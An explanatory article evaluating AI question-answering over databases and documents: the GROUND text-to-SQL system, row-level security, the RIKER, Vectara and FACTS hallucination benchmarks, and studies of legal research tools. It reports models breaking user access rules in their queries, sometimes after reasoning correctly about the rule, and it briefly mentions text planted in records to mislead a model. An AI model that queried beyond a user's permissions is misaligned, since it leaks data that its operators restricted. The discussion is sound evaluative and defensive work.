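AND region IN ('West')
```

Pillai compared four systems on 100 questions, 82 of which called for a query and 18 for an abstention. All four used Claude Opus 4.8. One had only the table structure, one retrieved descriptions of relevant tables and columns, and one had the approved definitions of measures. The fourth was GROUND. The error columns show the percentage of all 100 questions, and the last column covers only those that called for a query:

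| System | Any error | Wrong join | Double counting | Missing filter | Access rule broken | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table structure | 79% | 12% | 15% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Retrieved descriptions | 54% | 7% | 15% | 53% | 53% | 0% |
| Approved definitions | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 50% |
| GROUND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

We can learn little about the model from the two scores of 0%, because nobody could guess from the table structure that "service revenue" covers only closed, retail, posted work at active dealers. The retrieval system made fewer errors than the first partly because it produced fewer usable queries, as it often failed to find a measure and rejected the question.

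GROUND improved abstention only slightly. It handled 17 of the 18 unanswerable or ambiguous questions as intended, and the systems with the table structure and the approved definitions each handled 16.

GROUND used 10,714 tokens per question on average, five times as many as the system given only the table structure, and took 7.8 seconds instead of 6.1. Most of the tokens are definitions that don't change between questions, so caching them should cut the cost considerably.

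Software generated 70 of the 100 reference answers from the same definitions that GROUND uses, which weakens these results. Pillai therefore ran a second test, with 40 questions and hand-written reference queries, on public US vehicle-safety data that included 271,718 consumer complaints. An added access rule let each manufacturer's analysts see only complaints about that manufacturer's vehicles. GROUND got every result right, while the other systems got 62% to 68% right and broke the access rule on 25% to 33% of questions. GROUND scored 97% in three later runs with the same model.

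### Does enforcement explain the result?

Pillai concludes that "only enforcement delivers governance", but the comparison can't show this. All four systems were told who was asking, but only GROUND was told what that person was allowed to see. The others could have followed the rule only by guessing it. A fair test would need a fifth system with GROUND's prompt but without its checks.

Only 9 of the 82 questions that called for a query triggered any revision. On the other 73, the model's first draft passed every check, including the one for access. So with the access rule in the prompt, the model broke it in at most 9 first drafts, and perhaps in none, since other checks could have triggered those revisions. Most of the drop from 35% to zero therefore came from telling the model the rule. Enforcement may still be worth having, because even a few leaks would be serious if the rows were patient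 files.

Other evidence suggests that a rule in the prompt isn't enough. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of the tables, columns and operations that a user's role allowed. GPT-5 broke the rules even on the easiest set of questions, though relatively rarely. A small model specialised in SQL broke them on 65% of the BIRD questions. Sometimes a model reasoned correctly about a rule and then wrote a query that violated it. These models are more than a year old and the rules didn't cover rows, so the rates may not apply to a system like GROUND.

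A second problem with the zeros in GROUND's results is that the system revises a query until its checks pass, and Pillai then counts errors with the same checks. This nearly guarantees a score close to zero, and any error the checks miss won't appear in the results. The checks could miss errors because they rely partly on matching patterns in the query's text. For example, the condition `region = 'West' OR dealer_status = 'ACTIVE'` contains the required rule but also lets in other regions. GROUND looks for this kind of widening, but Pillai accepts that the checks could miss violations in unusual SQL.

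The accuracy on the vehicle data is better evidence, because the reference queries there didn't come from GROUND's definitions. But the correct answers depended on an access rule that the other systems never received.

### Access rules inside the database

It is safer to enforce the access rule in the database, where it doesn't depend on what the model writes. PostgreSQL and several other databases offer row-level security, which limits which rows of a table each user can see. An administrator sets the rule once:

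```
ALTER TABLE sales ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_region ON sales
  USING (region = (SELECT staff.region FROM staff
                   WHERE staff.login = current_user));
```

The database then applies this condition to every query on the table, whether a person or a model wrote it. If a model writes `SELECT SUM(packs) FROM sales` for the manager of the North, the total covers only the North. Adding an OR to the query can't bring in other regions, and the condition still applies if someone has planted text in a record to mislead the model.

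This works only if the database can identify the user behind each query. Many applications connect through one shared account, so they need to pass on the user's identity in a way that the model's SQL can't alter. In PostgreSQL, the table's owner and administrators also bypass the rule by default, so the model's queries shouldn't run under those accounts.

Fei and colleagues agree that the database should enforce access permissions, but point out that enforcement doesn't make the system useful. In their example, a sales analyst without access to employee records asks which departments have the highest sales per employee. The database blocks the query, and the system neither answers the question nor explains why it can't.

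Row-level security can also make an answer wrong without any error message. If the manager of the North region asks for national sales, the database returns only the North's total, and a model that hasn't been told about the rule will present it as the national figure. The model therefore needs to be given the rule so that it can label the number correctly. Neither the prompt nor the database prevents every indirect leak. For example, someone who can't see salaries may still be able to calculate them by multiplying hourly wages by hours worked.

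Some designs fall between these two. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a second model checks each query against the user's permissions before it runs, but the second model can also make mistakes. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) applies the rule while the model writes the query, by excluding continuations that would break it. This is stricter than a request in the prompt, but it covers only that model's queries, while a rule in the database covers every query.

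### What remains a matter of judgement

Pillai also wrote 40 harder questions about the vehicle data and tried them on four models. Sixteen asked for plausible measures with no approved definition, such as a "complaint severity index", that weren't on GROUND's list of terms to refuse. The table compares GROUND, averaged over three runs, with the average of the two systems that lacked approved definitions:

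| Model | Right without GROUND | Right with GROUND | Invented measures with GROUND | Correct abstentions with GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 86% | 7.5% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 91% | 4% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 60% | 1% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 25% | 4% | 71% |

With GROUND, the checks found no missing filter or broken access rule for any model in any run. But GPT-5.2 and Llama were no more accurate than without it, and more of their queries failed to run. Pillai blames the long prompt for Llama's failures. Opus made up a formula for year-on-year growth in all three runs, when it should have refused.

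Code can check a query against a list of existing columns, approved joins or required filters, but not whether the model picked the right entry for the user's words or should have noticed that no entry fits. GROUND's formula check, for instance, works well for approved measures, but the model still has to recognise when a user is asking for something else.

The same is true of conditions that come from the question itself. "Approved before 2015" should become `approved < 2015`. If the model writes `approved <= 2015`, the column exists and the required filters are in place, so the query would probably pass all of GROUND's checks. It would also return the right answer, because no medicine in the register was approved in 2015, so a test on this register would not reveal the mistake. Jin and colleagues ran into this problem in BIRD and had to change the data for six questions because wrong queries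 gave the same results as right ones.

A pharmacist could catch this error without knowing SQL if the screen showed the query's conditions in plain words, such as "approved in or before 2015". Ordinary code should produce that description from the query, because a description written by the model may repeat the pharmacist's question and hide the mistake.

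## How often do models invent answers when the documents are in front of them?

A model can get the answer wrong even when a search or query returns exactly the right records. It may misread a row or invent a fact that none of the records contains, such as a price for Alvorin.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured both kinds of error in 35 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The tests used 172 billion tokens over more than 4,000 runs. Roig did not test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Roig works for Kamiwaza, which sells AI software to businesses.

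### Documents written from a database

Real documents are hard to use as tests because someone has to read them and write down the right answers, and the models may already have seen them in training. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes a method called RIKER, which creates the facts before the documents. Software fills a relational database with invented people, companies, dates and sums, then inserts these facts into templates to produce documents such as leases. The templates vary the tone, section order and optional clauses, but no language model writes any of the text.

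The database is the answer key. It records which clauses each document contains and which it lacks, so a program can mark every reply without a human or a model as judge. Facts are also consistent across documents, so questions can span many files. For example, if one personnel file names the head of a department, the others name the same person.

Applied to the medicines register, the method would turn each row into a short leaflet and then ask questions about the leaflets. Roig reports four measures:

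| Measure | Questions it covers | Example from the register |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The answer is in one document | When was Alvorin approved? |
| Aggregation | The answer requires several documents | How many medicines contain tarvastin? |
| Fabrication | The documents hold no answer | What does Alvorin cost? |
| Faithfulness | Grounding and fabrication questions together | Either the approval year or the price |

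Fabrication is the share of wrong replies, so lower is better, whereas the other three measures are shares of right answers. The unanswerable questions ask either about someone not in the documents or about an optional detail that a particular document omits. Roig separates aggregation from hallucination because a wrong total may come from an overlooked document or an arithmetic error.

"Grounding" has an unusual meaning here. It measures whether the model finds the right fact, and no citation is involved.

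### The effect of length

Roig tested each model with documents totalling 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 English words) and, where its context window allowed, with 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The rates below are each model's lowest at any temperature (a setting for randomness) and on any hardware:

| Fabrication | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
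| Lowest rate of any model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| Models below 10% | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all lengths | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 invented answers to 1.19% of the questions that the documents didn't answer, the lowest rate of the 35 models. Most of the other leading models did so for 5% to 7%, and the median for all 35 was about 25%.

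The finding that every model exceeded 10% at 200,000 tokens partly reflects which models could take documents of that length. Five models stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, but Roig tested only one of them, Qwen3 Next, at 200,000. Its rate rose by just over two points. GLM 4.5 might have stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens if it had supported inputs that long.

The last row of the table avoids this problem because it follows the same eleven models throughout. Their median rate of invented answers hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then almost doubled. Averages also obscure abrupt failures by individual models. GLM 4.6 was among the best models at 32,000 tokens but invented answers to more than two thirds of the unanswerable questions at 200,000, a length it officially supports.

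Small differences between models mean little, because the same model's score can vary between servers. Qwen3 235B scored 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware. DeepSeek V3.1 varied much more, scoring 6.4% on Nvidia hardware and 14.4% on AMD's. Roig suspects that the two platforms were running different versions of the software that serves the model, since no other model's scores differed this much.

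### What the rate applies to

A fabrication rate of 6% means that the model invents answers to 6% of the questions that the documents don't answer, not 6% of all questions. If users ask 1,000 questions and 100 of them have no answer in the documents, the model will invent about 6 answers.

The other 900 questions produce errors too. If N is the number of questions, u the share without an answer, g the grounding score and f the fabrication rate, then

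```
expected failures = N · [ (1 − u) · (1 − g) + u · f ]
```

At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 answered 97.2% of answerable questions correctly (its grounding score) and invented answers to 6.35% of unanswerable ones (its fabrication rate). Given 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, it would fail on about 25 of the answerable ones and invent about 6 answers. Invented answers would outnumber the other failures only if over 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Some of those 25 failures may be harmless, though, because replying "unknown" to an answerable question also counts as a failure.

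A poor search increases the number of unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues fetched 100 Wikipedia pages per question, their keyword search missed 18% of the needed pages. If a search failed for 18% of the 900 answerable questions, another 162 would have no answer in the prompt. At the same 6% rate, the model would invent about 16 answers instead of 6. The true number could well be higher, since a failed search usually returns text that resembles an answer.

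### Finding facts and declining to invent them

A model that is good at finding facts in documents can still invent answers when the facts are missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had similar grounding scores (91.5% and 90.2%), but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions and Llama to 49.5%. A test with only answerable questions would not measure this difference.

Across the 35 models at 32,000 tokens, Roig's figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between grounding and fabrication. Roig is right that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are distinct abilities, but "weakly correlated" understates the link between them. A good grounding score is some evidence that a model will invent fewer facts, though exceptions like Llama 3.1 70B are too large to ignore.

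A model's family seems to matter more than its size. In the Llama 3.1 family, the fabrication rate was 40% for the model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), 50% for the one with 70 billion, and 27% for the one with 405 billion. Roig infers that models learn to resist fabrication through specific training. This is plausible, since developers can train models to abstain, but the study compares finished models without information on how they were trained.

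### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how much chance is involved when a model picks its next word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, while at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. Developers often choose zero for factual work because they believe it keeps the model accurate.

Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but a higher setting gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

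That conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison sets one temperature against three. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest fabrication rate in about 25% of the combinations. It had the lowest rate in 47%, nearly twice as many. The usual advice therefore holds up fairly well on this point, although the differences are small. The gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was typically about two percentage points at 32,000 tokens.

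Roig has better evidence of a different problem. With long documents and a temperature of zero, some models started repeating themselves and never finished their answer. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its replies at 128,000 tokens, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.59% and 0.05%. Once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, a model at zero keeps repeating itself, whereas a little randomness can break the loop.

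GLM 4.7 got stuck in a loop on 0.29% of replies at 128,000 tokens and zero temperature. Roig calculates that at that rate, a company with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day would see about 640 failed replies a month. Unlike an invented price, a loop is visible to the user.

### Newer models on the same test

By June 2026 the best models were far below Roig's 10%. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) extended the test to 91 models, counting different settings of one model separately. This time the models included some closed ones. Lewis works for Signal65, which lent Roig the test machines, and Kamiwaza was again a partner.

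At 200,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 fabricated answers to only 0.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the open model Qwen3.5-397B to 0.3%. Both wrote out their reasoning before answering. The other kinds of question gave Qwen3.5 more trouble:

| Qwen3.5-397B, wrong answers | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer in the documents | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Answer in one document | 0.9% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
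| Answer requires several documents | 1.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

If this model were asked 1,000 questions about single documents at the longest length, 100 of them unanswerable, it would probably invent no answers, but it would fail on about 41 of the 900 answerable questions. For a model of this quality, overlooking or misreading a fact is a much bigger risk than inventing one.

Questions that span several documents remain the hardest, and no model got more than 95% of them right at 200,000 tokens. The pharmacist's standing question, which asks for every medicine that meets three conditions, is one of these. An exact filter would be a better choice than a model for that question, provided the query is right.

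Letting a model reason first usually helped. At 32,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy over all questions from 88.7% to 97.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 58.8% to 96.6% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. A few Qwen models got worse, by up to about four points. An operator who turns reasoning off to save time or money can therefore get far more errors than expected from the published score.

RIKER's unanswerable questions are also fairly easy to recognise, because a simple text search would reveal when a name appears nowhere in the documents. Failed searches usually leave the model with text that is easier to mistake for an answer, as in Wang and colleagues' test, where Gemini 1.5 Pro gave false answers 54% of the time. That is an old model, so some of the difference is due to progress, but the 0.7% figure may not hold in cases like these.

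### Summaries and an automatic detector

An answer key works well for short replies such as a date or a sum. But many systems write paragraphs, which can mix true and unsupported statements in too many ways for a key to cover. To score longer text at scale, researchers usually use another model.

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a well-known hallucination leaderboard. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and asks for a short summary of each that uses only the article. A detector called HHEM then compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

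When Vectara launched this version, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Models hallucinated more on long and technical articles than on short and simple ones. All these models now have successors, so the figures are more useful for understanding the test than for judging current models.

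It may seem odd that the stronger models did worse. One possible reason is length. Vectara counts whole summaries, so a single unsupported detail is enough to fail one. If each statement has a probability p of being unsupported, independently of the rest, a summary with k statements fails with probability

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each statement independently has a 0.5% chance of being invented, a summary of five statements has a 2.5% chance of containing at least one invented statement, and a summary of twenty has a 9.5% chance. Two models with the same error rate per statement could therefore have very different scores if one writes longer summaries.

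The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not infer". Suppose a model reads the register and writes that Corvelin is the newest medicine in it. This follows from the approval years, but no row states it, so the sentence breaks Vectara's rule. A model that reasons well may be more inclined to write such sentences. How often that happens is an open question, but it would lower the model's score without misleading anyone.

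Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, which makes the rate look better, and publishes the share of articles each model summarised as a separate figure. In an August 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, an older version with about 1,000 texts, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but had summarised 89.5% of the texts. That is about 10 bad summaries and 105 missing ones per 1,000 texts. If the missing texts were hard and the model had hallucinated on a fifth of them, its rate over all the texts would have been about 3%.

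### A panel of judges

Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding tests long answers to requests about a supplied document. At launch, Google DeepMind (2024) used 1,719 examples and three language models as judges. The judges first reject answers that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers.

The first stage is needed because a model judged only on support could score well by copying one safe sentence from the document. Under the two-stage rule, a refusal or an evasive reply should fail.

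Using several judges limits the influence of any one of them. If one judge scores models from its own developer 6 points too high and the others don't, the average of three judges will be off by only 2. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the judges make, such as accepting a fluent sentence that slightly overstates the source.

The best model at the 2024 launch scored 83.6%. In March 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported GPT-5.2 in first place with 76.17%. The lower score doesn't mean that models had become worse, because Google had introduced better judges in the meantime. The 24% of answers that failed will also include some that didn't do what the user asked, so that figure isn't a hallucination rate.

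### How far to trust the judges

Automatic judges often disagree with people. Roig cites a 2024 comparison on the Beatrust Tech Blog between human ratings and scores from RAGAS, a popular set of automatic measures for RAG systems. The combined correlation was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is one company's test of one tool, and it predates the best current models. Still, a correlation that low casts doubt on a ranking in which the leading systems are only a point or two apart.

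The direction of a model judge's errors matters as well as their number. Roig cites research that identified twelve biases in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and text the judge itself wrote. Testing more questions won't cancel out these errors, because they push the score the same way each time.

Even an unbiased detector can distort comparisons. If h is the true share of bad summaries, c the share of them that the detector catches and a the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags, the published rate will be

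```
measured rate = c · h + a · (1 − h)
```

Suppose the detector catches 80% of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. The results would be:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% |
| 3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 18.4% |

The first model in this table has a tenth of the third model's true error rate, but about a third of its measured rate. For the most reliable models, most flagged summaries would be false alarms, so a low published rate may mainly reflect how the detector reacts to a model's style. Vectara's lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, so false alarms can't have affected more than 3.3% of that model's summaries.

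Vectara's own researchers have acknowledged weaknesses in current detectors. In response, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) built FaithJudge, which they describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It is a language model that judges outputs using examples of hallucinations that people have already labelled. They report that the examples make automatic evaluation substantially more accurate, though people still have to find and label them. They use FaithJudge to evaluate question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

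### Why the figures disagree

A single model can look excellent on one test and poor on another. On RIKER at 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 got 97% of all questions right, according to Lewis, while Vectara's detector flagged more than 10% of its summaries. The tests differ in nearly everything that affects the number:

| | RIKER | Vectara | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Short answers | Summaries | Long answers to requests |
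| Failure | A specific answer where none exists | A summary that the detector scores below 0.5 | An answer that is unsupported or misses the request |
| Refusal | Right, if the documents hold no answer | Left out | Should count as a failure |
| Marking | Answer key | One detector | Panel of models |

A system that declines whenever it is unsure would do well on RIKER's unanswerable questions, have a low hallucination rate on Vectara's test and lose marks on FACTS Grounding. RIKER is the closest of the three to how a pharmacist with one precise question would use such a system. Someone who wants a report on a medicine's history would learn more from the tests of longer writing.

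None of them replaces a test on the organisation's own records, at the length and with the settings it will use. Roig's method suits this well because it needs only a database and some templates, and it can test a whole retrieval system as easily as a model alone. Roig cautions that a system that can't find known facts in tidy invented documents will fail on real ones, but that success doesn't guarantee it will cope with real ones.

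For the medicines register, the test should include some questions that the documents nearly answer, such as asking for Alvorin's price when the leaflet for Besotan gives one, or for the date of Corvelin's withdrawal when the only withdrawal notice in the prompt is for a different tarvastin product. These would reveal more than questions about a medicine whose name resembles nothing in the register, which are too easy.

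## How often do tools built on professional databases get it wrong?

The tests in the last section gave a model the documents and graded its answers. A product for professionals also has to find the right documents, judge whether they still apply and attach a source to each claim, so its error rate includes mistakes from every step. The best evidence comes from law, where LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell research assistants built on large databases of court decisions and statutes.

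LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of the companies' products.

### The Stanford test

The researchers assembled 202 queries and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose queries afterwards that made the products look bad.

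| Type of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A bar exam question without the multiple-choice answers |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one federal circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

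The researchers also put the queries to GPT-4, which had to answer from memory, without a database. They told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. All the tests took place between March and May 2024, so the results describe the products as they were more than two years ago.

Three people with legal expertise marked the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked citations. A fourth person then marked 48 of the responses without seeing the first marks, and agreed with them on 41 (85.4%).

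Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

```
κ = (agreement observed − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

Here kappa was 0.77, which implies that the markers would have agreed on about 37% of the responses by chance. They achieved 77% of the possible improvement over that level. This is good agreement for legal judgements, but a different team could still have reached rates a few points higher or lower.

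The last column of the next table leaves out incomplete responses and follows from the others by division:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

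With 202 queries, the sampling error is about 5 points either way for a rate of 17% and about 6 points for a rate of 33%, so the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be due to chance.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but for different reasons. Practical Law searches only guides and articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often lacked the material to answer a question and declined. When it did answer, it was wrong or cited the wrong source almost half the time.

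All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. However, GPT-4 answered more of the queries than either Thomson Reuters product, and when those products did answer directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of their advantage therefore came from answering fewer queries. Only Lexis+ AI both answered a high share of the queries and hallucinated clearly less often than GPT-4.

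Earlier research found that general-purpose models hallucinate on 58% to 82% of legal queries, but it used a different set of queries, so the gap between 58% and 17% doesn't measure how much the databases helped. People often compare the two sets of figures, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's own summary of the study, also cites the earlier range.

Westlaw's poor result is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%. By that rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the gap between the two products.

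### Why the tools went wrong

The products list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answer and work out what had probably gone wrong. An answer can have more than one cause of error:

| Contributing cause, share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
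| The source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly about the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The main problem in Lexis+ AI was the search, while in Westlaw it was the model's reading of the search results. Each percentage for Lexis+ AI is based on only about 35 answers, but the difference between the tools is large, and the two companies would need to fix different things.

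In one search failure, Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude". The phrases are similar but have unrelated meanings, and confusing such phrases is a typical mistake of similarity search. In a typical reading failure, Westlaw reported that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

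In the most troubling errors, the tools present overruled law as valid. Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, that let police search a car without a warrant when the driver couldn't produce the required documents. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* This is like telling the pharmacist that Besotan is authorised and citing the notice of its withdrawal. The cited case is real, relevant and still good law, so only someone who reads it will find the error.

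An exact filter on status prevents this in the medicines register but would work less well for case law, because one decision can settle several points and a later court may overrule only one of them. Westlaw already marks a case with a red flag if it is no longer good law on at least one point, but a filter that removed every flagged case would also remove the points that still stand. A useful filter would need a status for each point of law, so someone would have to separate the points first.

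A crude filter can make an error harder to find. Magesh and colleagues found Westlaw answers that stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the system wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag. If so, the filter kept the false statement but removed the citation that would have warned the reader.

The products also confused the ranks of courts. Westlaw reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska decision didn't mention the US Supreme Court case.

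### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study had a real weakness because it compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters said was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the problem in detail. The researchers replied that they had asked for Westlaw's general tool three times and that the company had refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they added the tool to the study within weeks. Westlaw's tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

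LexisNexis objected to the definition. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". He said the company's promise was that a linked citation leads to a real document the user can open. This promise is easy to keep and protects the user very little. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge.

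Pfeifer also pointed out that LexisNexis released a new version in late April 2024, just after the test. The study's results don't apply to that version.

Thomson Reuters made the most substantial objection, in a post by Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management. He wrote that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. In the internal tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the 90% with the study's 42%.

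Both numbers could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They state that their rate is not an estimate for all legal queries. If Westlaw's tool answered 42% of such questions accurately and 95% of everyday ones, it would reach 90% overall if about one customer question in ten was difficult.

The objection that the test was unrealistic is weaker than it seems. The products scored highest on the strangest questions, which had false premises, so removing these would have lowered their overall scores. (The marking was lenient here, because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources also counted as correct.) Lawyers also need research most when the law is unsettled or varies between courts, so the hard questions matter more than their share suggests.

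Outsiders can't check the 90% figure because the post includes neither the questions nor the graded answers. A critic quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) complains that both vendors disputed the method and pointed to internal data instead of publishing their own benchmarks. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, however, LexisNexis advertised the study's finding that its product was accurate more than three times as often as Practical Law.

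### A newer test of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI

A lawyer writing in LLRX advises reading the Stanford study with caution because both companies have since released new products: LexisNexis' Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. Independent tests of these products are rare. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, notes that legal AI changes quickly while evaluations appear slowly, and that each evaluation covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

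*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent study. It covers the fifty-state survey, a heavily advertised feature of both companies' products that reports how every US state treats a legal question. Lexis+ AI runs these surveys through Protégé, and Westlaw through AI Jurisdictional Surveys.

The test has 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answers come from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling each year. In the results below, precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the laws on record that the tool found:

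| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best ordinary RAG system in an earlier test | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Tossing a coin would get about half of these questions right, so 58% and 64% are poor scores. Westlaw answered "yes" to roughly 1,190 questions, and 596 of those answers were wrong according to the answer key. For example, it mistook laws that let states deduct child support from unemployment benefits for laws covering overpaid food stamps. Lexis+ AI made few such mistakes but missed about seven in ten of the laws on record, too many for a survey meant to cover every state.

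Lexis+ AI also gave inconsistent answers. The researchers asked it 24 of the questions twice, first in a survey of all states and then for three states at a time. Half of its answers changed, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% in the full survey to 83% with the narrower requests.

This test counts a missed law as an error, while the 2024 study would often have counted the same response as incomplete, so these numbers aren't hallucination rates and shouldn't be compared with that study's 17% and 33%. The test also covers only one area of law. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters of input, against 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question they gave it. That is partly unfair to Westlaw's model, although its customers face the same limit.

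STARA, the best system, comes from the researchers' own group and works differently from ordinary retrieval. It splits each state's laws into provisions and attaches the definitions, cross-references and headings needed to understand each one. A keyword filter then narrows down the provisions, and a language model judges all that remain. This is close to the design recommended earlier for leaflets, which also applies exact filters before a model, and it has the same weakness that the filter can exclude relevant text. A third of STARA's 69 misses came from only two questions, and the researchers blame keyword filters that excluded provisions with unusual wording.

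STARA's thoroughness makes it slower. It takes about 50 minutes to survey fifty states on one question when running four tasks at once, whereas vendors of the commercial products promise results in minutes.

The answer key was incomplete. When the researchers checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 turned out to be real laws that the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. But the researchers corrected only their own system's score, because Westlaw had too many apparent false alarms to check by hand.

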